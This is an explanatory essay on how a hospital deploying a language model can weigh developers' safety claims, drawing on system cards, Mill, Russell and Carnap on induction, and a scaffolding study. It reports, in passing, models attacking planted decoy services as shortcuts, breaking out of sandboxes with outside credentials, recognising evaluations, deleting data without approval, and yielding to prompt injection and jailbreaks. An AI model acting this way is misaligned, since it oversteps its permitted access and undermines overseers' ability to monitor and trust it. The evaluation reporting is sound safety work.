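# Verifying a developer's general safety claims by testing the deployment cases that matter

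## What does a developer claim when it calls a model safe?

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it receives and can increasingly operate other software. Training one costs more than most organisations can afford, so a small number of companies train the models, and hospitals, banks and government departments buy access to them. The companies test their models before release and publish results, usually with some statement about safety. The buyers must then decide how far to rely on that statement in their own setting.

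The *developer* is the organisation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains a model and publishes claims about its safety. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the model in a particular service. The deployer runs a *system*, which consists of the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools and filters, and the user interface. The *deployment context* consists of the system's users, their tasks, the stakes and the human oversight in one setting.

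People easily confuse a model with a system because companies sell both under one name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. A safety claim about Fable's successor, Fable 5.2, is about a system of three models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic serves an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 if the subject is cybersecurity and from Claude Opus 5 if it is biology.

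An *evaluation* is a systematic test of what a model or system can do or tends to do. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that models can be compared. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system behaves harmfully. Red-teamers often look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. Developers collect the results of this testing in a *system card*, a report that accompanies the release of a model. Most of a card's contents come from offline evaluations, which are tests outside live use. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that its cards describe offline evaluations unless it notes otherwise.

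### A hypothetical hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose model to answer patients' questions about their medication through its website. It expects about 100,000 conversations a year. Patients would ask whether to take a missed dose late, whether a painkiller is safe alongside a blood thinner, or whether to stop a course of tablets because of a rash. The hospital would write the model's instructions, connect it to its own drug leaflets and decide when a pharmacist takes over.

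The harms to worry about here are mostly undramatic. The model might confidently state a wrong dose, fail to mention a drug interaction, or reassure someone who needs an ambulance. The hospital's managers have been told that the model is safe, and they want to know what that means.

### What "safe" can mean

If "safe" is a *universal claim*, it means that the model never behaves harmfully, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. If true, this would settle the hospital's question, since it covers the hospital's conversations. It is also very easy to refute, because one harmful answer anywhere is enough.

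A *rate claim* is more modest. It puts harmful behaviour at or below a stated frequency over a stated range of use. If a developer could show at most one seriously harmful answer in 10,000 medication conversations, and if the hospital's patients resembled the people in the test, the hospital should expect up to ten such answers a year. Managers can work with that figure. They can compare it with the record of a pharmacists' telephone line, or decide that ten is too many. Without the stated range the figure is useless to them, because they cannot tell whether their own patients fall inside it. (Whether even a sound general claim is good grounds for trusting the next case is a separate question of logic.)

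"Safe" can also mean that the model has not crossed a danger threshold. The developer defines a level of hazardous capability, such as the ability to help build a weapon, and judges that the model falls below it. The hospital can infer almost nothing from this about how the model will answer patients' questions. A model that is very bad at designing pathogens can still wrongly tell a patient to double her dose, while one above a cybersecurity threshold might answer medication questions well.

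Finally, the developer may mean that safeguards are in place, such as training to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring and restrictions on access. The hospital would need to know whether those safeguards operate in the product it buys. It would also need to know whether they detect the errors it fears, because a filter that catches recipes for nerve agents does not check drug doses.

Much of what developers publish fits none of these readings, because it compares one model with another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes the model as "generally safer to use in agentic contexts" than the previous Sonnet, where agentic contexts are tasks that a model carries out with tools and some independence. Anthropic's launch post *Claude Opus 4.6* claims a safety profile as good as or better than that of any other frontier model. The Filipino edition of OpenAI's launch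 page *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the most intelligent and most aligned in the world, where "aligned" means roughly that it acts as its developer and users intend. These claims are not blanket assurances, although they sound like them. A model can be the safest on the market, or make half as many errors as its predecessor, and still not be safe enough for a given job. A comparison with an older model is useful to a deployer only if the deployer knows how the older model performed on the same job.

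### Anthropic's claims for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, opens with claims about which capability thresholds the model has reached. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic places Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but below CB-2, reasoning that it differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of the weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2. On AI research, Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace the company's own scientists and engineers.

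Such claims depend on how the developer defines its thresholds. A critic on LessWrong, in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic raised the CB-2 threshold. The older wording concerned a model that could help threat actors create or obtain such weapons and deploy them, while the newer wording requires that the model could substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic called the change a clarification. If the critic is right, a model below the new threshold may already have reached the old one. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts that the newer Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have put it above. He also rejects the company's decision that the model falls below a threshold for speeding up AI research. These complaints are serious because outsiders cannot check a model against a threshold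 they do not know. The dispute changes little for the hospital, though, because neither version of the CB-2 threshold concerns medication advice.

Anthropic also rates as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The rating is a judgement of likelihood with no number attached, so nobody can confirm it by counting failures. The Fable 5.1 card says "low" rather than "very low" because recent disclosures about the conduct of Anthropic's models in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The supporting argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which is organised around eight numbered claims and resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a defined use. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities,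 or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The rating and its supporting argument concern only catastrophic harm, so a model could regularly give a small number of wrong doses and still be rated "low".

For everyday behaviour, Anthropic compares the model with Claude Opus 5 and reports mixed results. Overall, the two performed broadly alike on Anthropic's standard safety evaluations. The share of harmless responses to single requests fell slightly, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model's responses improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent without Anthropic's product safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

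The result on illegal substances looks closest to the hospital's concerns, but it only measures whether a model withholds help it should not give. A patient with five prescriptions should get help, and that help must be correct.

Anthropic applies the same expanded biological protections to Opus 5.5 as to Fable 5.1, and describes Opus 5.5's cybersecurity protections as comparably robust. It has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but how much this shows depends on how hard the searchers tried to find one.

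### OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The overview consists of seven statements, most of which compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Statement in the overview | Reading | What the hospital would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Astra reaches the Critical level of cyber capability, and stronger protections surround it | Threshold (crossed) and safeguards | Whether those protections bear on medication advice at all |
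| Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol | Comparison | How often ordinary questions go wrong when nobody is attacking |
| Astra is better aligned than Sol | Comparison, with a rate behind it | The rate in conversations with patients |
| Monitoring for misalignment covers tool-using deployments | Safeguards | Whether the monitoring covers its own interface |
| Astra is harder to monitor than Sol | Comparison, unfavourable | What else would reveal a fault |
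| Astra acts more responsibly in browsing and office work | Comparison | How it would handle the hospital's tools and records |
| Astra is safer in higher-risk scenarios | Comparison | Whether medication errors are among the scenarios |

None of the seven is a universal claim, and five are comparisons. The threshold statement is a warning that at the Critical level, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model because its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The full report behind that decision is internal, but OpenAI publishes a summary in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The leadership's determination is the nearest thing to an overall verdict in either developer's documents, but it concerns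 whether OpenAI should release Astra to the public, which is a different question from whether a hospital should use it with patients.

The card also gives the rate behind the alignment statement. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding tool. It kept each earlier conversation fixed, had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, and used an automated monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

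This is a properly stated rate claim, with a count, a denominator, a definition of the behaviour and a range of use. Applying the 0.063% rate to the hospital's 100,000 conversations would give a meaningless figure of about 63 serious incidents a year, because patients do not ask for help with software and the grading scheme was designed for misconduct by a coding agent, not for wrong doses. OpenAI presents the result as a signal about internal deployment rather than a direct measure of safety outside the company.

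Even within one subject, the choice of test can change how safe a model appears. Prompt injection is an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, ran 1,810 curated attacks and estimated that an attacker with fifteen attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for Sol. Both results support the claim that Astra is more robust, but a deployer who saw only the first would be much less worried than one who saw only the second.

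OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitoring to Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces customers' software uses to call the model. If the hospital's contractor built the assistant on that interface, the hospital would be using Astra without that monitoring. OpenAI concedes that even where the monitoring runs, it may miss misbehaviour or intervene too late.

The card's health results come closest to what the hospital needs. On HealthBench Professional, a public benchmark for clinicians' uses, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 after an adjustment for answer length, 4.2 points above Sol. On the general HealthBench it scored 58.3. The benchmark awards points against a rubric, and OpenAI adjusts for length because longer answers have more chances to earn them. The score measures the quality of answers, so it does not show how many would endanger a patient. The hospital needs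 to know how often that would happen among its own patients.

### The limits that developers state

If a manager reads that a model is the "most aligned in the world" and tells colleagues that it is safe, the manager, not the developer, has made the blanket claim. The developers' technical documents are more careful, and they caution against overstating either a model's safety or its risks.

Some published figures probably make a model look worse than it would in daily use. OpenAI built its benchmark of challenging prompts around cases that earlier models handled badly, and it ran the tests without the finished product's safeguards. It warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Its factual-accuracy tests also use conversations that users had flagged for errors.

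In one test, OpenAI planted decoy services near very difficult hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack them as a shortcut. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world, because the test involved two planted services and an unusual task. Six days after the release, it expanded its discussion of these limits, adding that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

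Newer documents follow the same pattern. In late September, OpenAI added appendices to the Astra card on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a line of always-on agents called dots. In November, Help Net Security reported the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic again rates their risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. The company tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment that a model should not leave. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Both new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

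Developers are cautious even about applying safety results from one version of their own product to another. OpenAI treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computation when it answers, but it tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computation could materially change the risks. By comparison, the hospital would change the instructions, the documents and the users all at once.

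## Does a general claim or a tested case give better grounds for trusting the next case?

Suppose a developer claimed that its model never gives harmful advice, and supported the claim with thousands of tests in which the model gave none. The hospital's managers could then reason about their next patient in two ways. They could accept the general claim and conclude that this patient will get safe advice because everyone does. Or they could argue directly from the tests that the model will probably answer this patient safely because it answered everyone in the tests safely.

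John Stuart Mill, Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap all argued that reasoning through a general claim makes a conclusion about the next case no firmer than reasoning directly from individual cases, even though the general claim sounds weightier. They were largely right, but their argument settles less of the hospital's problem than it first appears to.

### Russell, Mill and the mortality of Socrates

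The best-known version of this argument is in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). In the chapter *On Our Knowledge of General Principles*, he discusses the textbook example: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. Russell argues that what we really know is that certain men, A, B and C, have died. If Socrates is one of them, we don't need the general statement. If he is not, we have to infer his mortality from theirs, and Russell thinks we should do so directly, without first concluding that all men are mortal.

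Russell argues that if all men are mortal then so is Socrates, but Socrates could be mortal even if some other man were not. On the same data, "Socrates is mortal" is therefore at least as probable as "all men are mortal", and normally more probable. He concludes that for generalisations from experience, arguing from known cases to the next case is "always theoretically preferable".

He does not extend this to mathematics. Once we understand that two and two are four, further examples add nothing, and we can safely apply the rule to pairs of people we have never counted. No number of deaths makes us that certain that all humans are mortal. We can imagine the immortal Struldbrugs of *Gulliver's Travels*, but not a world in which two and two make five. The claim that a language model is safe is like the claim that humans are mortal, because developers mostly reach it by running the model and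 looking at what happens.

Much of this was already in Mill's *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843). The chapter *Of the Functions, and Logical Value, of the Syllogism* starts from an old complaint that it is circular to argue that Socrates is mortal because all men are. Nobody can be sure that all men are mortal while unsure about Socrates, so the general statement cannot prove anything about him. Mill accepts the complaint. Yet his readers believed that the Duke of Wellington, then alive, would die, and they would have said they believed it because all men die.

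Mill argues that the inference happened earlier, when people concluded from the deaths they knew about that everyone dies. The general statement records that conclusion, and applying it to the Duke is only reading the record back. The known deaths are still all the evidence, and putting a general proposition in between adds "not one iota" to the proof.

A system card is a set of notes in Mill's sense, but someone other than the reader took them. Managers who read only that a model is safe have the conclusion without the cases, which on Mill's account supply all the evidence. They have to ask what the developer tested to judge how far they can rely on the conclusion for their patients.

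Mill thought general statements were useful. He tells of a Scottish manufacturer who hired an English dyer, famous for his colours, to teach the other workmen his skill. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful and could not state his rule, so he could teach nobody. A pharmacist who tries the hospital's assistant for a fortnight and comes away with a good feeling about it is in much the same position. Her judgement may be excellent, but her colleagues cannot check it, and the hospital loses it when she changes jobs. Writing down a general claim, with the cases behind it, at least lets other people challenge it.

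### Counting safe cases

Russell's argument ranks the two statements but does not measure the gap between them. Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, set out a way to calculate it using a "degree of confirmation", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

The simplest calculation needs two assumptions. Every conversation has the same unknown probability of being safe, and before any testing we regard every value of that probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. (Statisticians call this a *uniform prior*.) Averaged over all those values, the chance of *n* safe conversations in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the chance of the longer run by the chance of the shorter one gives the probability that, after *n* safe conversations out of *n*, the next *m* will all be safe:

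(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Carnap's measure gives the same result when the language contains only one basic property. Suppose the hospital has tested its assistant in 100 conversations and found no harm.

| Conversations still to come | Probability that all of them are safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 91.0% |
| 100 | 50.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% |

The same hundred tests make it very likely that the next conversation will be safe, but very unlikely that the next thousand all will be. If the number of future conversations has no limit, the probability that all of them are safe falls to zero, however many tests have gone well. Carnap acknowledged that this result may look astonishing, since scientists often speak of well-confirmed laws, but he thought they mean something else by the phrase. Someone who has seen many white swans and no others will bet that the next one is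 white, but not that every swan in the universe is. In Carnap's view, a law is reliable if its next instance is highly probable, and we can calculate that probability without using the law.

The difference is starkest when something goes wrong. One harmful answer among the hundred tests would refute the universal claim for good, but it would lower the probability that the next conversation is safe only from 99% to 98%. Managers who had staked everything on the universal claim would have to throw it out, while managers who had been counting cases would make a small correction. (They should still find out what went wrong, because a fault that will recur tells them more than the count does.)

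A claim also becomes less probable as it rules out more kinds of event. Suppose an inspector has examined half of a very large population and found no violations. On Carnap's measure, a law that excludes one elementary kind of case then has a probability of about one half, and a law that excludes three has a probability of about one eighth. A claim that a system is "safe" usually excludes many kinds of event, such as wrong doses, missed interactions and false reassurance in an emergency. A general safety claim is therefore less probable both because it covers many people and because it rules out many kinds of harm.

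These figures depend on the starting assumptions. The uniform prior gives the first conversation only an even chance of being safe, which is very pessimistic for a commercial product. Managers with any reason to believe the developer would start with a higher probability, although how much higher is a hard question. The zero probability for universal laws is also a less serious objection to general claims than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists it among the better-known problems with Carnap's theory, because a physicist might reasonably give a law some positive probability. Several later philosophers proposed ways around it. For example, the correction rule in Holm's *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations* (2013) lets a universal statement have a positive probability even in an infinite domain.

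A small change to the prior shows why the repair matters. Suppose the managers begin with a 10% chance that the assistant never does harm, and spread the other 90% evenly over the possible rates of safe conversations as before. After 100 safe tests, the probability that it never does harm rises to about 92%. In the table, the same evidence left the universal claim at zero because the managers had given it zero probability at the start.

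Russell's ordering still holds after the change, because the next conversation has a probability of about 99.9%, which is higher than 92%. But the gap is now small, so the size of Russell's advantage depends on what we believed before testing as well as on the tests.

### What the general claim contributes

It would be a mistake to conclude that anyone who reasons through a general claim ends up with less confidence in the next case. Let *U* be the universal claim and *C* the statement that the next conversation is safe. The rules of probability require that

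P(*C*) = P(*U*) + P(not *U*) × P(*C* given not *U*)

The next conversation is safe if the universal claim is true, but it may well be safe even if the claim is false. Suppose the managers give the universal claim a probability of 0.6 and think that, if it is false, 95% of conversations are safe anyway. Their confidence in the next conversation should then be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98, and 0.6 is only a lower limit. Someone who reasons directly from the tested cases to the next one, without using the universal claim, should also get 0.98 if they have the same evidence and prior beliefs. Russell's preference for this direct reasoning is therefore good advice for people who would otherwise take 0.6 as the answer, but it does not show that general claims are a worse kind of evidence.

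The formula also helps with a disagreement between Russell and Mill. Mill held that evidence too weak for one of the two conclusions was also too weak for the other, whereas Russell thought that the conclusion about Socrates was better supported than the general one. Mill is right in the extreme case where a false universal claim would mean that every conversation was harmful. P(*C* given not *U*) would then be zero, and the claim about the next conversation would be exactly as probable as the universal claim.

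Some software faults are similar. If the hospital loads a leaflet with the wrong maximum dose into the assistant, every patient who asks about that drug may get the same wrong answer. Other faults turn up once in thousands of conversations with no obvious pattern, and for these Russell's gap is wide. The managers need to know which kind of fault they are worried about before they can say how much a universal claim would add.

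The universal claim is false for present-day models if it covers all their uses, so it adds nothing to the hospital's confidence. OpenAI counted 34 serious flags for Astra in its own employees' coding work, and these refute the claim unless all of them were false alarms. With P(*U*) at zero, the hospital's confidence has to come entirely from the other term in the formula, which depends on how rare failures are and whether this patient's conversation is likely to be one of them.

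Russell's argument has a further limit, which matters more for the hospital. He compared two conclusions from the same data, but the managers usually have to choose between different data, perhaps 50,000 tests that a developer ran on all sorts of people and 100 that the hospital ran on its own patients. His inequality doesn't show which set to prefer, so it would be wrong to cite him in support of a small local test against a large general one. The 50,000 tests are plainly better if they are relevant to the hospital's patients, but their relevance is what is in dispute.

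### Reasons that go beyond counting

The deaths we have counted are only one reason we believe that people are mortal. Russell mentions another, that a body like a man's seems bound to wear out sooner or later. He then sets physiology aside to consider the count alone. That is fair enough in an argument about counting, but it leaves out what is probably the stronger reason for expecting the Duke of Wellington to die.

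Understanding a mechanism can support a general claim with evidence beyond a count of past cases. For example, what we know about hearts and arteries in living people, or about ageing in other animals, can support the claim that everyone dies. Understanding the mechanism can also help us identify which differences between cases matter. A doctor who knows why a drug damages the kidneys can predict trouble for a patient with kidney disease even if the trial included no such patients.

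In software, the best examples of such general claims are about what a system has the means to do. If the hospital's assistant has no connection to the prescribing records, and nobody can act on its instructions without a pharmacist's approval, it cannot change a prescription by itself. One careful check of the permissions supports that claim better than 10,000 conversations in which no prescription happened to change. Comparable claims about what goes on inside a model are much harder to establish.

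Mill could rightly reply that our knowledge of mechanisms also comes from particular cases, since somebody had to observe that organs wear out and that permission settings work. The probability inequality holds here too, since "this assistant cannot change a prescription" is at least as probable as "no system with these permissions can". But the mechanism connects the hospital's system to a great deal of evidence beyond its past conversations. The managers would ignore that evidence if they followed Russell's advice by looking only at earlier conversations.

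### When the next case is unlike the others

Whether the managers reason from a general claim or directly from the tests, they have to assume that the next conversation resembles the earlier ones. Russell illustrates the danger with a chicken that a man feeds every day of its life until he wrings its neck. After 100 mornings with food, the formula above would give a 99% chance of food the next morning. The arithmetic would be correct, but the estimate assumes that the next morning is like the others, which is false on the morning the man kills the chicken.

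Carnap's system makes a version of the assumption explicit. His measure gives two individuals the same probability of having a property if the evidence contains no information about either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this symmetry is hard to defend when we already know that the individuals differ in distinctive ways. A hospital often knows of such differences. Its patients may be older than the people in a developer's test and take more drugs, and each difference is a reason to doubt that the tested conversations and future ones are interchangeable.

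Carnap also considered how much evidence a single similar case provides. If two things share some known properties and one has a further property, this raises the probability that the other has it too, usually by a small amount. The increase grows with the number of similar cases, and is larger when the shared properties are specific rather than vague. A report that one other hospital used the same assistant without trouble is therefore weak evidence. Reports from forty hospitals with similar patients and the same drug leaflets would be much stronger.

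The best set of tests depends on whether the aim is to support a general law or to predict a particular kind of case. Carnap imagines three physicists who each heat a hundred pieces of metal to test the law that all metals expand when heated. One uses only iron, another uses iron and copper, and the third uses six metals. Carnap says the third has tested the law best, which is surely right for the general law. But a builder who works only in iron would learn more from the hundred pieces of iron.

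A developer whose customers include law firms, schools and games companies has good reason to test widely. A hospital needs many test cases like the ones it will face, but they should still vary, because a hundred questions about paracetamol would show little about how the system answers questions about blood thinners.

### Rates and reference classes

Since the universal claim is false, a hospital is more likely to be relying on a rate claim, such as one seriously harmful answer in 10,000 medication conversations. The managers cannot apply Russell's reasoning again to treat this general claim as a cautious lower limit for their own case. Unlike a universal claim, which covers every hospital, a claim about an average may be true overall but badly wrong for any one of them.

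Suppose that one in every thousand of the developer's test conversations resembled those at this hospital. An overall harm rate of one in 10,000 would then be compatible with a rate of one in ten among those conversations, provided that all the others were harmless. This is an extreme case, but the published average does not rule it out. The managers could be certain that the developer's overall rate was correct and still not know whether their own patients were safe.

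Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference class problem*. An event belongs to many classes and may have a different frequency in each, and it is often unclear which frequency to use. For example, a woman of 82 who takes a blood thinner might ask the assistant whether she can have ibuprofen. Her question belongs to the class of all medication conversations, the class of questions about drug interactions, and the class of questions from people over 80 who take blood thinners. If the assistant's harm rates in these classes were one in 10,000, one in 500 and one in 60, it would be unclear which rate to use as the risk to her.

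Narrower classes resemble her case more closely, which is a reason to prefer them, but they contain fewer past cases, so their rates are less certain. If we keep adding details, the class will eventually contain only her conversation, which has not happened yet and so has no frequency. There is no general rule for how many details to include.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects the other leading interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection in medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat a probability for one patient as a *credence*, a degree of belief. Devanesan replies that the difficulty remains, since a doctor still has to decide which facts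 should constrain the belief. Likewise, if the hospital's figure of "one in 10,000" comes from the wrong group of people, calling it a degree of belief about the woman's question doesn't fix the error.

The problem is less severe for someone responsible for many cases. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) concludes that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the problem when they make predictions for many people at once, although they cannot solve it for an individual. The hospital's managers mainly care about the total number of harmful answers in a year. They may be able to estimate that total reasonably well without settling the correct probability for the 82-year-old woman.

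To do so, they need to know how the rate varies between kinds of conversation. Suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to one in 10,000 routine questions and one in 500 questions about interactions. If interaction questions made up 5% of the developer's test, the developer would correctly report a rate of about 20 harmful answers in 100,000. If they made up 40% of the hospital's conversations, the hospital should expect 86 in 100,000. The developer's figure would be too low for the hospital by a factor of more than four, even though the assistant would be equally good at each kind of question in both places.

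The hospital could do this calculation itself if the developer published separate rates instead of a single average. Even then, the rates would help only if the hospital's questions about interactions were similar to the developer's. If they weren't, the rate for interaction questions could mislead the hospital just as the overall average could, though probably by less.

### A deployment is also a generalisation

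If the managers tested the hospital's own system, they would no longer be inferring anything from other people's conversations, but "this deployment is safe" would still be a general claim. It covers every conversation the assistant will have with every patient for as long as the hospital uses it, and almost all of those conversations have not happened yet.

Carnap argued that an engineer who relies on the laws of mechanics to build a bridge is betting only that this bridge will not be a counter-instance to those laws, or perhaps that none of the bridges he builds in his lifetime will be. He does not mean to bet that the laws hold without exception throughout time and space. Carnap treats the bridge as a single instance, but the people who use it need it to stand up to every lorry and every storm for decades. Similarly, a deployment counts as one case among all the places where people use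 the model, but as 100,000 cases a year for the hospital.

Russell's inequality therefore applies to the deployment as well. If "safe" means "never harmful", then "the model is safe everywhere" is at most as probable as "the model is safe in this hospital", which is at most as probable as "the next conversation in this hospital is safe". The managers have to decide about the second claim, which can still be improbable when there is good evidence that the next conversation will be safe. After 100 local tests without harm, the uniform prior gives a probability of only 0.1% that a whole year will pass without harm. Raising that probability to 50% would require 99,999 safe tests, almost as many as the year's conversations.

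The local claim must therefore also be stated as a rate. With the same prior, 100 clean tests imply an expected harm rate of about one in 102, or some 980 harmful answers a year. Few hospitals would accept that, even though the next patient has a 99% chance of getting a harmless answer. Larger tests and better prior evidence can greatly lower the expected rate, but a sample cannot establish that every future conversation will be harmless.

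Local testing reduces the number of assumptions the hospital has to make. It no longer has to assume that coders resemble patients, or that a bare model behaves like one connected to the hospital's leaflets. It still has to assume that the patients who write in next winter will resemble the people in the test, and that the system will stay the same. If the developer replaces the model in March, the hospital will be running a different system from the one it tested in January.

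## Why can the same model be safe in one deployment and unsafe in another?

The hospital would also be running a different system if it kept the model but rewrote the instructions or loaded different leaflets. If it moved the assistant from the pharmacy's web page to the emergency department's, the patients and their questions would also change. The developer's published results would stay the same in each case, because the model they describe would not have changed.

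Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the dependence as a formula:

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

*B* is the behaviour of the deployed system. *M* is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *S* is the *scaffolding*, which is everything else in the system, such as its instructions and tools. *C* is the deployment context. The formula means only that behaviour depends on *M*, *S* and *C*, but that is enough to support an argument about what a test can establish.

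### Two clinics with one model

Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two clinical deployments of one model. Deployment A passes each question straight to the model and shows the user its first reply. Deployment B has scaffolding that requires the model to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. If someone asks about a drug interaction, A answers without asking for more information, while B says which patient details are missing and gives no definite answer until someone provides them.

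A test of the model alone must give the same result for A and B, because they contain the same model. Since A and B behave differently, nobody can work out from that result which behaviour a patient will meet. Statisticians say that such data do not *identify* the quantity of interest. More such tests would not help, because they would still examine only the part that A and B share.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that the model alone does not determine the behaviour. The model could still matter a great deal. If behaviour barely changed from one set of scaffolding to another, tests of the model would be a good practical guide to a deployment, even though they would not strictly identify the behaviour there. Every test also includes some scaffolding, because even the simplest needs a prompt and some settings. A developer therefore measures *f*(*M*, *S*₀, *C*₀), with its own prompt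 and test questions, while the hospital wants to know *f*(*M*, *S*₁, *C*₁), and experiments are needed to find out how much the two differ.

Deployment B is probably safer for a patient with a drug allergy, but it may be less safe for a man who mentions, while asking about his new tablets, that his face is swelling. He needs to be told to call an ambulance, and questions about his medical history would delay that.

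### One instruction, three models

After the thought experiment, Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small real one. They gave 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, which are all older than the models discussed so far. Twelve questions left out information needed for a good answer. The other three were complete, to test whether a model would ask for more details when none were missing. Each model answered every question under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts.

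Two trained coders scored each transcript from 0 to 2 without knowing which instructions had produced it. They looked at whether the model clarified the request, whether the user could steer its approach, and whether it helped the user check the answer, which the paper calls *verification support*. The table shows the average verification support scores on the incomplete questions.

| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
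|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State uncertainty and assumptions, and offer ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When instructed to support checking, Claude scored at the top of the scale in all twelve transcripts, but the instruction made no measurable difference to GPT-4o. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, though with so few transcripts that pattern could be chance (*p* = 0.063). A hospital that copied the instruction into a system built on GPT-4o because of Claude's result would probably have gained nothing.

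Deployment B in the thought experiment depends on scaffolding that makes the model ask about missing details, but the clarification scores suggest that instructions alone may not do this reliably. One of the four sets of instructions was meant to make the models ask. It raised Claude's average clarification score from 0.25 to only 0.67 out of 2, and GPT-4o's from 0.83 to 1.00, while Llama's stayed at 0.33. The instruction to propose a plan raised Claude's score more, to 1.17. A deployer that wants to be sure the questions are asked should put them in a form that the patient completes before the model receives anything, so that the software guarantees the patient sees them.

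The experiment supports the claim that instructions and models interact, but its scope was narrow. It used only twelve incomplete questions for each combination of model and instructions. The scaffolding was only prompts, without retrieval or tools, and no real users took part. The coders scored whether an answer helped with checking, not whether it was correct or would have hurt anyone. Vishwarupe and colleagues call it a stress test and do not claim that the results hold for other models or settings.

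### What the public benchmarks score

Developers could narrow the gap if their benchmarks covered how a system interacts with its users. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 well-known benchmarks for eight such properties, again with two outside coders, who agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. None of the benchmarks measured whether a system's output helps the user check it. Only τ-bench, which tests tool-using agents under a company's policies, received even partial credit for measuring whether users can steer the process.

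WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million logs of people using chatbots. Some tasks are several turns long, but the benchmark scores only a single final response against a checklist. A developer can therefore advertise results on real users' questions without having tested how its model behaves over a conversation.

The audit has weaknesses too. Its eight properties come from research on how people interact with computers, including work by the audit's own researchers, who accept that a different research tradition would have produced a different audit. The scoring was also strict. One coder wanted to give the benchmark HELM partial credit for its explanation metrics, but the final score was zero because those metrics are meant for researchers rather than users. The audit did not include HealthBench, the source of OpenAI's health results for Astra. It is good evidence of a gap in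 the benchmarks it covered, but it cannot show that nobody measures these properties.

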